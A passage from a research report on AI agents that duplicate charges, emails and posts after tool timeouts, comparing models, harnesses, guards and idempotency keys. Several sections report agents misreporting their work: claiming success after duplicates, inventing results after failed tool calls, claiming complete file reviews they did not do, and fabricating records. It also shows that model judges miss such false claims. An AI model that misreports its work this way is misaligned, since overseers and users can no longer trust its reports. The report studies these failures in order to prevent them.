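The same reasoning applies to an agent that charges again only some of the time. If it recovers 70% of lost requests within T seconds, it will also duplicate at least 70% of the requests that take effect after T. It can lower this duplication rate only by leaving more lost requests unpaid.

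The proof no longer holds if the agent knows the longest time a request can take. The agent can then wait that long, plus any lag in the query, and check once. A query that also shows unfinished requests would work too. Liu and colleagues built one into their simulator, where it reports "not executed" only after the original attempt has ended without an effect. With an idempotency key, the agent can retry without checking.

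### How often do agents duplicate a late commit?

Li's first experiment also covered redelivery and late commits with a fixed delay of 90 seconds. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Late commit | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% [13–42] | 74% [57–86] |
| GPT-6 Sol | 46% [30–63] | 74% [57–86] |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65% [48–79] | 74% [57–86] |
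| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% [51–82] | 74% [57–86] |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59% [42–75] | 74% [57–86] |
| Grok 4.7 | 72% [55–85] | 75% [58–87] |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 70% [52–83] | 75% [58–87] |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% [54–84] | 75% [58–87] |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% [66–93] | 85% [68–94] |

The six frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of late-commit runs and 0.5% of lost-reply runs, although both begin with the same timeout. Claude Opus 5.5 created no duplicates when a query could resolve the fault, but it did about as badly as GPT-5.4 mini on late commits.

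GPT-6 Astra did much better than the other models, probably because it asked the simulated colleague more often, as it did when its LinkedIn post timed out. GPT-6 Sol rarely asked. In Li's second experiment, it checked and then repeated the action in 59% of late-commit runs and escalated in only 12%.

Li also grouped the late-commit runs by what the agent did after the timeout. In 297 runs it repeated the action within a minute, and 69% of these had a duplicate. In 123 runs it waited at least a minute before repeating, and all 123 had a duplicate. In another 84 runs it never repeated the action, and 99% of these ended with exactly one effect.

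These figures come from late-commit runs, in which the original request always goes through. Leaving it alone is therefore always right in these runs, and a repeat always adds a second effect unless something protects against it. The 31% of quick repeats that did no harm probably mostly involved actions that had a key or were harmless to repeat. The figures do not show that an agent should never repeat an action, because if the request had been lost, an agent that did nothing would have left the job unfinished.

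The 123 duplicates come only from agents that waited and then repeated the action, so they don't show that waiting is useless. An agent that waited long enough, found the effect and stopped would not have produced a duplicate.

Most of them seem to have started counting the lag from the wrong moment. In 99% of these runs, the query lagged, and the agents waited for the documented lag after receiving the error. Suppose an agent submits an email at second 0, receives a timeout at second 30 and knows that the Sent folder may be two minutes behind. It waits two minutes, searches the folder at second 150 and finds nothing. But the email only goes out at second 90, so it may not appear until second 210. The agent would be 60 seconds too early for any lag L, because it checks at second 30 + L and the email may not appear until second 90 + L.

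Instructions also affect how often agents duplicate an action. When Li removed the sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, the duplicate rate after late commits rose from 58% to 71% over 204 matched pairs. For redelivery, it rose only from 74% to 75%, as expected when the agent receives no error that could make it cautious.

Models also tended to retry in Liu and colleagues' single-decision test. When the query found nothing and no key was available, GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry in 93% of 384 decisions and GPT-5.4 in 76%, although a retry creates a duplicate in two of the three hidden situations.

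However, the prompts either described the evidence only as "weak" or didn't describe it at all, and they didn't mention that the query could return stale data or that the request might still be running. Liu and colleagues therefore don't count these retries as violations of a stated rule. The models also ran with reasoning set to "none", so the rates may be higher than in normal use.

### What does the redelivery rate measure?

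Eight of the nine models had a redelivery rate of 74% or 75%. These models differ widely in other respects, which suggests that the rate depends mostly on the tools.

Li's list of tasks allows a rough check. The two versions of the twelve tasks contain 69 actions that can receive a fault. Ten of them accept an idempotency key (charges and Mastodon posts), and eight are harmless to repeat without one, such as refunding a charge or setting a ticket's status. The other 51, including every email, ticket and deployment, have no protection, so if the network delivers the request twice, it will take effect twice whatever the agent does.

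The lowest possible score was 51 out of 69, or 74%. A model that never sent a key would have had duplicates in 61 of the 69 cases, or 88%, so scores could differ by at most 14 percentage points. A model that scored 74% sent a key with every action that accepted one, and a single missed key would have raised its score to 75%. GPT-4.1's 85% suggests that it usually left the key out, although Li could not complete all of its runs.

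The redelivery rate depends heavily on which tools a company's agent uses. The same models would rarely create a duplicate if the agent only charged cards through a service that accepts keys, but would create one every time if it only sent emails through LIMBO's mail service.

The same count applies to the late-commit column, where a model that protects every action it can and repeats all the others would also end up near 74%. Grok 4.7's 72% is close to that, so it duplicated nearly every late commit it could. By the same estimate, GPT-6 Astra duplicated about a third of the unprotected actions, and the frontier models together duplicated about three quarters.

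### When the query is out of date

A query that returns out-of-date results can mislead an agent even when the original request was not late. In 947 runs where only the acknowledgement was missing and the agent checked before retrying, Li found a duplicate rate of 13.4% when the query could lag and 0.8% when it was always current. Li had predicted this difference beforehand, and it was statistically significant (p = 0.005).

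An agent can avoid these duplicates, unlike those after a late commit. The action took effect before the timeout, so an agent that waits for the full lag after the timeout and then checks will find it. The agent has to know how long the lag can be.

Real billing services have such lags, and the safe query differs from one service to another. According to Stripe's *Search*, developers should not use search right after making a charge, because new data normally takes up to a minute to become searchable and can take longer during an outage. Stripe recommends its list queries instead, which do not have this delay. An agent that searched for the 40-dollar charge at second 35 could therefore miss it, but would find it by listing the customer's charges.

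The subscription billing service Chargebee explains in *Read consistency* that retrieving a single record always shows its current state, but list queries may not include a recent change. An agent that has learned from Stripe to trust lists would be wrong to do so here. The agent may not be able to retrieve the new record directly either, because it usually needs the record's identifier, which was in the lost reply.

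Stripe's warning about outages also means that "under a minute" is not a safe waiting time. Timeouts are probably more common during an outage, so an agent is most likely to depend on the search when the search is furthest behind.

Mansoor and colleagues try to allow for this by letting their check return "unknown" as well as "true" and "false". If the answer is unknown, their wrapper waits and checks again. But a lagging service returns an empty list with no sign that it is out of date, so the check wrongly returns "false" unless whoever writes it knows about the lag and treats an early empty list as unknown. Mansoor and colleagues accept that without idempotency keys, checking gives only best-effort protection.

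A check can also fail because the query is too narrow. LIMBO's search tools return a record only if it contains every word of the query. An agent that searches the Sent folder for "Lumen 7.11.2 announcement" will miss an email that lacks the word "announcement", however long it waits. A list limited to the five latest posts could also miss the agent's post on a busy account.

### Why did agents do better with no query at all?

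Li found that the frontier models duplicated unprotected actions least often on services where they could not check anything. They did so in 13% of runs when the service had no query, compared with 28% when it had a query that was always current and 31% when the query could lag.

These figures combine lost replies, misleading 500 errors, partial batches and late commits. The rates for current and lagging queries are close because late commits, roughly a third of the runs, cause duplicates with both kinds of query.

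The agents usually asked the simulated colleague when they had no query to run. If a query was available, they normally relied on it, and most repeated the action after an empty result. Li concludes that a query that misses lagging or unfinished actions is worse than none, because agents trust it instead of asking.

That conclusion depends heavily on the colleague, who is always right and takes 15 simulated minutes to answer. An action delayed by 90 seconds takes effect well before then, so asking the colleague includes a long enough wait. A real colleague who checked the list immediately would find it empty, as the agent did.

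The 13% also comes only from posts on the simulated network X, which just one of the twelve tasks involves. In Sun's study, agents did not become careful when they had nothing to check.

However, agents seem to avoid repeating an action even without an answer. In a separate test where the colleague never replied, agents created duplicates in 26% of runs, compared with 28% when the colleague did reply. These figures cover all kinds of action, so they do not show what would have happened on X alone, but they do suggest that few agents gave up waiting and repeated the action.

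Given this finding, it would make sense to include a query's limits in its result, such as the time up to which the list is complete or a note that one request is still pending. An agent that saw this would have a reason to wait or ask someone. Removing queries would be worse, because agents also need them to recover from lost replies.

### How long would an agent have to wait?

Waiting works when there is a known limit on how late a request can arrive. The internet's main transport protocol has relied on it for decades. RFC Editor's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)* requires a computer that closes a connection to keep a record of it for twice the maximum time that data is assumed to survive in the network. Old duplicates should have disappeared by then, so they cannot be mistaken for part of a new connection.

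Li tested whether the same idea works for agents. When an agent tries to repeat an action whose outcome is unknown, a wrapper around the tools holds the repeat back. It waits for the longest delay assumed possible, counted from when the original request was sent, plus the documented lag of the query. It then checks whether the action took effect, and lets the repeat through only if the check finds nothing. Four models ran 34 actions under each setting of the assumed delay.

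When the real delay was always 90 seconds, the result depended on whether the assumed limit was longer than that. Without the wrapper, agents achieved exactly-once success in 39% of runs. With it, they reached 43% when the assumed limit was 60 seconds and 99% when it was 120 seconds. The longer limit raised the average length of a run only from 2.9 to 3.8 simulated minutes, which is worthwhile if the service guarantees a limit of two minutes.

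Li then switched to the variable delays of 40 seconds to 2 hours. The logarithm of the delay is spread evenly between ln 40 and ln 7200, so a wait of D seconds covers a share of (ln D − ln 40) / (ln 7200 − ln 40) = ln(D/40) / ln(180) of the delays. A five-minute wait covers 39%. The table compares the formula with the delays Li happened to draw and shows how well the agents did.

| Assumed limit | Delays covered (formula) | Delays covered (Li's 34 draws) | Exactly-once success | Average length of a run |
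|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (check at once) | 0% | 0% | 36% | 2.8 minutes |
| 1 minute | 8% | 12% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 50% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 60% | 62% | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| 1 hour | 87% | 82% | 84% | 49.9 minutes |

The two columns of covered delays differ because Li drew only 34 delays, one for each action. In a sample that small, a gap like the one between 39% and 50% is not surprising. The sample has somewhat more short delays than the formula predicts and slightly more delays of over an hour, so a larger one would probably make the five-minute wait look worse and the one-hour wait a little better.

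The success rate is higher than the share of delays the wait covers because some runs succeed even when the wait is too short. About a quarter of the actions have a key or are harmless to repeat, and some agents never try to repeat the action. These cases account for the 36% success rate when the wrapper checked immediately, which was hardly better than the 34% without a wrapper.

Waiting longer has diminishing returns. Each time the wait triples, it covers another 21% of the delays, but the first tripling, from five minutes to 15, adds ten minutes and the next adds thirty. Even with an assumed limit of one hour, 16% of runs ended with a duplicate, presumably nearly all from the six actions delayed by more than an hour. A company using that limit would have to accept runs of about 50 minutes and would still charge some customers twice.

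A more accurate query would do little to change this. Li also let a wrapper check the service's true state with no lag. With the 90-second delay, exactly-once success was still only 54%, because the true state did not yet include the original request. When the wrapper could also see requests in progress, success rose to 100%.

With the variable delay, a wrapper given the exact time each request would take effect achieved 99%, and its runs averaged 19.5 minutes. Li describes this as the best any waiting strategy can do. Most of that time is unavoidable, since the average delay in this range is (7200 − 40) / ln(180) seconds, or about 23 minutes.

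Li chose the range of delays, so it is unclear how far these numbers apply to real services. Li also added the waiting experiment after seeing earlier results, so it is exploratory. A two-hour limit would have covered every delay in the simulation, but the agents could not know that because none of LIMBO's tools documents a limit. Li notes that few real services document one either.

Some services could use features they already have to limit how long a request keeps running after the caller gives up. gRPC sends the caller's deadline with the request, and the service tracks it independently. If the developer makes every slow step stop at the deadline, little work should continue after it, and the service could publish a short limit that agents can rely on. This would not help with a request already handed to a separate queue, unless the service passes the deadline to the queue too.

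## Do agents say when they do not know what happened?

Even a careful agent can't resolve every timeout. When it has to stop, the 40-dollar charge may still be in a queue and the list of charges still empty. The agent can no longer guarantee the right outcome, but it can accurately report what it knows so that someone else can finish the job.

A useful report covers what the agent attempted, what it saw, what remains unknown and who can settle it. For the charge, it might read like this:

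> At 10:00 I tried to charge customer C-17 $40 for invoice 1042. The request timed out after 30 seconds. At 10:05 the list of charges did not show this one, but it may still go through. I have not tried again. The billing team can check whether the request is still pending.

If the agent tried again, its report should mention both attempts. With only one confirmation for two requests, the agent doesn't know what happened to the other request. If it reports only "invoice paid", the billing team has no reason to look for a second charge.

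LIMBO makes this measurable by having the agent end every run with a report that contains a status, a short summary and a list of uncertain operations. The agent can also call the simulated colleague before it finishes. An agent that mentions no doubts has left empty a list that it was asked to fill in by the system prompt.

### What did agents report after a duplicate?

In Li's first experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate. The agent reported "completed" in 90% of them (95% interval: 78 to 96%). In 80% of the 1,279 runs, it also listed nothing as uncertain. Li had predicted only that this second figure would exceed 20%.

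The count excludes the free-text summary, so an agent that mentioned the timeout there but left the list empty is recorded as having raised no doubt. A larger problem is that many of these agents had no sign that anything was wrong, because a redelivery comes with an ordinary confirmation.

Li does not break the 1,279 runs down by fault, but the published totals allow a rough estimate. Eight models had 1,616 runs with either a late commit or a redelivery. If half of those were redeliveries, and 74% of the redeliveries had a duplicate, redelivery accounts for about 600 runs, or 47% of the 1,279. The same method gives the other rows below.

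| Fault | Runs with a duplicate (estimate) | What the agent saw |
|---|---|---|
| Redelivery | 600 | An ordinary success |
| Late commit | 470 | A timeout |
| Lost reply, misleading 500 or partial batch | 190 | A timeout or a 500 error |
| All others | 20 | Various |

Suppose the agents reported "completed" and listed no doubts in all 600 redelivery runs, as one would expect after an ordinary success. Then they reported "completed" in about 550 of the other 680 runs (81%) and listed no doubts in about 420 (62%). If some of the redelivery reports expressed doubt, the shares for the other runs would be higher. So agents usually reported success even when they had seen an error, but they gave some sign of trouble in somewhat more than a third of these runs.

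### Ignorance, carelessness and false reports

If an agent sends one charge and receives one confirmation, but a redelivery causes a second charge, its report of one charge is wrong, though its ignorance is justified. Training the agent to be more honest would not change the report, because it already reports everything it saw.

GPT-5.4 mini showed careless confidence when it sent a duplicate email after a misleading 500 error. It had no evidence that the first email had failed to go out, and it could have listed that email as uncertain.

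Claude Opus 5.5 was less careless with its LinkedIn post, because it checked the list before posting again. But the first attempt could still have taken effect after that check, so it still belonged among the uncertain operations.

A report is false if the agent's own records contradict it, for example if the agent listed the charges, saw two and reported only one. Li's totals do not show how often agents made false reports, so that evidence has to come from other studies.

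### When do agents ask for help?

LIMBO's system prompt mildly discourages asking by telling the agent that the user is unavailable and that it should call the colleague only if it needs that person to intervene. Even so, the frontier models usually called the colleague when the service offered no query. One of them, GPT-6 Sol, escalated less often after late commits when told that a layer of software around the tools would check before any repeat (3%, down from 12%).

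Overall, agents rarely called the colleague. In Li's second experiment, agents without added help used an average of 0.6 simulated minutes of the colleague's time per run. If this figure counts the full 15 minutes each answer takes, they called in about one run in 25.

Advice did not make agents call the colleague more often. One version of the system prompt told agents to escalate, or to report the operation as uncertain, if they could not confirm whether an irreversible action had taken effect. The colleague's average time fell to 0.3 minutes with this prompt. This may be because the prompt also told agents to check first and allow for delays, which could have settled some doubts without a call, or because agents reported more operations as uncertain instead.

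If the colleague never answers, the agent should stop, report the task as "partial" and list the action as uncertain. The duplicate rate hardly changed in Li's test of this case, but that is weak evidence that agents handle silence well, because a missing answer can't change the rate much if few agents ask for one. With the extra software layer in place, agents escalated in 6% of these runs, and the duplicate rate was 34% whether or not the colleague answered. The duplicate rate also doesn't show whether the agents that got no answer reported their uncertainty.

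### Are agents more careful when an action cannot be undone?

Li's agents were about 3 percentage points more likely to repeat an irreversible action without checking first than a reversible one. A person, by contrast, might hesitate longer before resending an email that may have gone out than before repeating a post that is easy to delete.

The test was inconclusive, however. Li had planned to show that the two rates were practically equal, which required the whole 90% interval for their difference to lie within 5 percentage points of zero. Its upper end was 8.5. The difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.25). Agents may treat both kinds of action alike, or they may be somewhat less careful with the irreversible ones.

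For emails, at least, the agents could read in the tool's description that sent messages cannot be recalled. But emails and ticket comments differ from the other actions in more than reversibility. For example, the Sent folder lags, while most of LIMBO's lists are current. A cleaner test would use the same action twice and change only whether the agent can undo it.

### What do agents do with a wrong or missing result?

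*AgentCheck* looks at how agents use faulty tool results. It records a run in which every tool works, then repeats the task with one reply changed and compares the two runs. It has 120 scenarios, ten for each of twelve faults. Fixed rules decide whether the agent passed, and a language model adds labels for behaviour such as expressing uncertainty.

The best of five agent configurations used DeepSeek and passed 105 scenarios, and the weakest used Llama and passed 77. All five did worst when the reply looked normal but was out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. Of these 40 scenarios, the DeepSeek agent passed 29 and the Llama agent passed 13. In one, the agent had to give India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure with its year attached. Three of the five agents presented that figure as current.

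Explicit errors could also lead to invented results. In one run, Llama called a tool to check whether the schedule for a recurring job was valid, and the call timed out. Llama still reported that the schedule was valid and that it had created the job. DeepSeek handled an error more honestly. When a service refused it permission to write a file, DeepSeek investigated for several steps and then reported that it lacked permission.

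An automatic retry raised Llama's pass rate on timeouts and similar errors to 100%, from as low as 30%. Retrying is a good remedy for a tool that checks a schedule, but not for one that charges a card. Each scenario contains one fault, and the paper describes both its rules and its language-model judge as fallible.

Agents seem much more likely to respond dishonestly when the tool's reply does not report a failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made Gemini 2.5 Flash call tools that never returned a usable value. They counted a response as dishonest if it presented an unsupported value as fact or gave a false excuse for not answering. On 688 questions, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. The rate was 0% when the tool's reply was a timeout or a server error, but 45.3% when it had the status "ok" and "[REDACTED]" in place of the value.

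Agents that change things can be misled in the same way. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to return an online order, received a forged success message from the test, and declared the job finished without checking the order's status. On the tasks where the test interfered, four of the six agents that worked from the page's text declared completion in at least 99% of runs, and 54 to 85% of those runs had failed.

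These results may help explain the confident reports in LIMBO. When an agent repeats a charge after a timeout, the last reply it receives is normally a success message.

### How often do agents claim work they did not do?

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on false reports. The researchers asked agents based on twelve models to review collections of files, then checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened. A file counted as covered if the agent saw at least one line found only in that file.

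In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also tested in Li's experiments, left 59 of its 100 reviews incomplete and admitted it in three. Claude Opus 5 left 61 incomplete and admitted it in 25. No tool failed in these runs, and the evidence against each false claim was in the agent's own records.

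Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review also missed more of the defects planted in the files: 58%, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. But there were only five review tasks, and Smyth and colleagues made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. The rates are therefore probably higher than they would be in everyday work.

In some logs, the agent records that information is missing before it invents an answer. In examples from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), agents noted "No results found!" and then gave a confident answer. In the most serious cases, the agent invented medical records or policy reports, saved them under the requested file names, and used them as if it had downloaded them. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common the behaviour is.

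The best figure for ordinary use comes from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, 69% overstated success. In one example, an agent said its change ensured the database tables would exist, but its code skipped every command that would have created them. The user found out only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

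*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the final state of simulated services. When agents failed at customer-service tasks for an airline or a shop, they claimed success in 45 to 48% of cases. In a telecoms task, where the simulated customer could also check the state, the figure was 3%. The customer's ability to check may explain the lower rate, but Advani warns that one such setting can't rule out other explanations. In another test, on apps such as email and payments, agents filled in a status field, as they do in LIMBO. They wrote "success" in 76% of 1,879 failed runs. That figure excludes agent designs that never reported failure, and the models were older.

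Having another language model read the run is a poor way to catch these claims. Advani tested five models as judges with several prompts. The best judge, allowed to flag 10% of the customer-service runs for review, caught 13% of the false successes, barely more than the 10% that random selection would catch. The judges tended to believe confident closing messages. A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 72%, although half of its flags were false alarms.

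### Does asking for a status help?

To reduce invented values, Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt that required the model to state whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. The share of dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Of the 688 responses, 92 improved and one got worse.

LIMBO's report already has a similar field, yet most agents left it empty after a duplicate. In the retrieval test, the failure is visible in the reply, and the model only has to look at it before answering. LIMBO's field is instead for outcomes the agent doubts, and an agent that has just received a confirmation may have no doubts left. A field for the number of requests sent and confirmations received for each action would not depend on the agent's doubts. After a timeout and a successful repeat, it would show two requests and one confirmation, though it could not reveal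 a redelivery.

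## Should the model, the harness or the tool prevent duplicates?

Even if the model reports honestly what it did, someone else still has to find the second charge and refund it. It would be better to prevent that charge, which can be done in the model, the harness or the tool. The model can check what happened before it repeats an action. The harness can hold back a repeat or attach an idempotency key to it. The tool can accept such a key as part of its contract, which is the full set of guarantees it provides about repeats, keys, queries and delays.

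Li built LIMBO to compare the three. The results suggest that tools should accept a key for every action that does harm when repeated, and that the harness should keep the key the same. The model's judgement matters most when a query can show what happened.

### How much each part explains

Li fitted a regression that predicts whether a run will contain a duplicate from three facts: the language model, the contract of the affected tool and the type of fault. A measure called McFadden's pseudo-R² shows how much these facts help:

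R² = 1 − ln L(fitted) / ln L(constant)

L(fitted) is the probability the regression assigns to the observed results. L(constant) is the corresponding probability for a rule that predicts the average duplicate rate for every run. R² is 0 if the three facts don't improve the prediction and 1 if they allow perfect prediction.

The three factors overlap, so it is hard to separate their contributions to R². For example, a partial batch can occur only with the one tool that accepts batches, so knowing the fault also reveals the contract. Shapley shares account for this overlap by averaging how much each factor raises R² across all six orders in which the factors can be added to the regression.

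| | A query settles what happened | A query cannot settle it | All runs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 53% | 8% | 9% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% | 36% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% | 56% |
| Pseudo-R² | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Runs with a duplicate | 11% | 66% | 38% |
| Number of runs | 1,696 | 1,616 | 3,312 |

For lost replies, misleading 500 errors and partial batches, the 53% means that knowing which model ran accounts for about half of what the three facts can predict together. It doesn't measure what share of the duplicates models cause.

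The figure also depends on which models are in the test. The eight models here had duplicate rates from 0% to 43% on such faults. In a later experiment with only frontier models, the model's share fell to 39% and the contract's rose to 42%, because the models behaved more alike. If every model created duplicates at the same rate, the model's share would be zero, even if that rate were high.

The contract's 81% covers late commits and redelivery, and it also reflects LIMBO's mix of protected and unprotected actions, so the underlying rates are easier to interpret. When an action took effect despite an error, frontier models duplicated it in 1.5% of runs if the tool accepted a key, in none if the action was harmless to repeat, and in about 30% if the action was unprotected but the agent could look it up. The frontier models attached a key in 98% of the runs where they could, without being told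 to, and the two weaker models did so in 85%.

Li planned only the analysis in the last column. In that analysis, the model looks almost irrelevant because late commits and redelivery produce far more duplicates than the other faults. The split came later and is exploratory, but it agrees with the duplicate rates for each fault.

### Do commercial harnesses behave differently?

Before the experiments, Li predicted that the harness would account for at least 10% of the explained variance. It accounted for 3% when a query could show whether the action had taken effect and 0% when it could not.

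GPT-5.6 Sol gives the clearest comparison because it ran in all four harnesses. On faults where the action took effect or the network delivered it twice, it created duplicates in 35% of runs in the minimal harness, 37% in GitHub Copilot CLI, 35% in Hermes Agent and 36% in Codex CLI. Token use differed far more, averaging about 153,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run in Codex CLI and 12,000 in the minimal harness.

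Smaller differences between harnesses could still exist. Claude Opus 5.5 duplicated 50% of late commits in Copilot CLI, 62% in the minimal harness and 67% in Hermes, but the intervals are wide (31 to 69% for Copilot CLI), so chance could explain these differences.

The setup also made the harnesses more alike than in normal use, because Li gave them all the same opening instructions and restricted them to LIMBO's tools where possible. LIMBO's simulated timeouts probably didn't test how the harnesses themselves handle broken connections. The experiment shows that these three products didn't change how a model reacted to a timeout it could see, but it doesn't rule out a harness causing duplicates. The next experiment included a simple way for a harness to cause them.

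### Automatic retries, advice and a guard

Four models faced the same eight faults with different remedies. The table shows the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once.

| Remedy | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| Automatic retry after any timeout, server error or rate limit | 51% | 51% | 51% | 48% |
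| Automatic retry after 503 and 429 errors only | 80% | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| Advice in the system prompt | 78% | 77% | 77% | 67% |
| Check before any identical repeat | 78% | 77% | 73% | 62% |
| Guard | 76% | 77% | 76% | 76% |
| Perfect knowledge of what each request will do | 88% | 88% | 88% | 83% |

Automatic retries lowered the average from 72% to 50%. They also removed nearly all the difference between the models, because the software resent the request before the model could decide what to do. A team could easily miss the damage, because automatic retries were the best remedy in the table by any measure that ignores duplicates. The agents still completed every task, with fewer tool calls (6.6 instead of 8.7) and in less than half the simulated time.

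Retrying only after 503 and 429 errors did no harm, because in LIMBO those errors mean the action did not take effect. So a harness can keep automatic retries for clear failures but should switch them off for timeouts and other server errors unless the action is safe to repeat.

Advice to check first and reuse keys mainly helped the weakest model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, and a guard helped it more. The guard is under 200 lines of code between the model and the tools. When a model repeats an action whose outcome is unknown, the guard first checks whether the action took effect. If query results lag, it waits out the documented lag and checks again. If no query is available, it blocks the repeat and prompts the agent to escalate. The guard also attaches a key where the tool accepts one and notifies the model when an outcome is unknown.

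Across the four models, the guard eliminated duplicates after lost replies, misleading 500 errors and partial batches. This brought MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59% to 76%, level with the much stronger models. The guard did not reduce duplicates from redelivery, and duplicates after late commits rose from 61% to 68%.

Most of that rise came from GPT-6 Sol, whose late-commit duplicate rate went from 50% to 71%. With the guard in place, it escalated less often, and it checked and repeated the action in 88% of late-commit runs, up from 59%. Li attributes this to the guard's note telling the model that the guard would verify before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol seems to have relied on that check, but the guard's query could not detect a request in progress either.

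This explanation is plausible but untested. Li removed the guard's parts one at a time, and the duplicate rate was 36% both with and without the note. However, that test covered only the two models the guard helped most, and GPT-6 Sol was not one of them. Until someone repeats it with GPT-6 Sol, it would be sensible to follow Li's advice and have the guard either attach keys silently or say that an outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it.

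The last row of the table gives the best result any software on the agent's side could achieve with these tools. The wrapper had advance information on whether each pending request would take effect, and it suppressed unnecessary repeats. Even so, 105 runs had a duplicate, and in 95% of them the duplicate was a redelivery of an action that accepts no key.

### How strong is the case for checking in a wrapper?

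Mansoor and colleagues report much larger gains from a wrapper that checks before it retries. They tested one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks at three fault levels, with 25 runs for each combination of task, level and method. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate side effect.

| Task | Fault level | Baseline | With the wrapper | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 0.0502 |
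| Activate a customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 0.0622 |
| Activate a customer | High | 72% | 20% | 0.0005 |
| Record an invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 0.0040 |
| Record an invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 0.0157 |
| Record an invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 0.0002 |

Mansoor and colleagues write that the reduction is significant in all tested settings, but the first two comparisons are not significant at the usual 5% level. The other four would remain significant after a Holm correction for six comparisons, so the wrapper very probably did reduce duplicates.

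The bigger problem is that the baseline was instructed to retry without checking and to omit idempotency keys. The comparison therefore shows that checking is better than retrying with no safeguards, but not how much the wrapper would help a model without those instructions.

LIMBO partly answers this, because its "check before any identical repeat" condition is modelled on this wrapper. Compared with letting agents decide for themselves, the condition changed exactly-once success by −1, 0, −1 and +3 percentage points. This doesn't contradict the wrapper's result, because LIMBO used stronger models, and late commits and redelivery limit what any check can achieve. The two results do suggest that adding a second check to an agent that already checks would help little.

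In a separate comparison on the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues tried a version of the wrapper that checks but never retries. It succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for the baseline. They conclude that checking matters more than retrying. But the timeouts in this test come after the service has begun the action, which favours an agent that never retries.

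The wrapper's key can also fail to prevent a duplicate, because it includes a rough time stamp and so changes from one time interval to the next. Suppose the intervals are five minutes long. The agent charges the card at 10:04:50, the request times out, and the model calls the tool again at 10:05:20. The wrapper computes a new key, and the service treats the second request as a new charge.

The wrapper's own retries do not have this problem. The interval is presumably meant to allow a later charge that the agent intends, such as next month's subscription. Including an invoice number or billing period in the key would also allow that charge, without an arbitrary boundary.

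### Why reusing one key is enough

Li proves that if the service honours keys, an agent can safely keep resending a request with the same key until it receives a confirmation.

The proof assumes that the service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers repeats with the original result. It also assumes that an interrupted batch resumes where it stopped. Let N be the number of times the charge takes effect.

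1. Every copy of the request carries the same key, including one still waiting in a queue and one that the network delivers twice. The service carries out that key at most once, so N ≤ 1.
2. The agent stops only after a confirmation, and the service confirms the charge only if it has taken effect. So N ≥ 1.
3. Therefore N = 1.

The argument doesn't depend on what happened to the first request, so it holds whether that request was lost, took effect, is delayed or arrived twice. It also holds for partial batches. If the service wrote three of six rows before the timeout, the repeated request adds the other three.

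A key therefore solves even the late commits that checking cannot, because the agent no longer has to find out what happened.

The second step of the proof requires that a confirmation eventually arrives. If the service stays down, the agent must eventually stop without knowing whether the charge took effect, though it can be sure that the charge was not duplicated.

### What happened when every action accepted a key

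To test this, Li added an optional key to every action that does harm when repeated, explained the key in one sentence of the tool's description, and changed nothing else. The table shows the share of runs with a duplicate, averaged over the same four models.

| Fault | Original tools | Original tools and guard | Keys everywhere | Keys everywhere and guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
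| Misleading 500 error | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Partial batch | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

Without a guard, the agents attached a key in 98% of runs with a fault, and that alone removed most of the duplicates. Keys also saved time because agents did not have to wait for a late request. With variable delays of up to two hours, agents using both keys and the guard achieved exactly-once success in 94% of runs, and runs averaged 1.5 simulated minutes. Agents that waited up to an hour had achieved 84%, in runs of about 50 minutes.

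The agents were still following the instruction to do everything exactly once. Li did not repeat the test without that instruction, so agents with ordinary instructions might attach keys less often.

The remaining late-commit duplicates occurred when the agent did not use the same key for both attempts. None of the 432 repeats that reused the original key produced a duplicate. Duplicates resulted from 68% of the 56 repeats that followed a first attempt without a key, and from both repeats for which the agent invented a new key.

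The guard attaches keys automatically, yet it lowered late-commit duplicates only from 9% to 7%. This is probably because the guard adds a key to the first request when the model leaves it out, but the model then writes its own key for the repeat. Li suggests that the harness should assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies later.

To prevent duplicates, the harness has to detect when two calls have the same purpose, even if their wording differs. LIMBO's tools have a hidden description listing the fields that identify an action, so a harness could compare the recipient and subject of two emails and ignore the body. If the list is too short, the harness will block a second email that the user wants, so someone who knows the tool should choose the fields.

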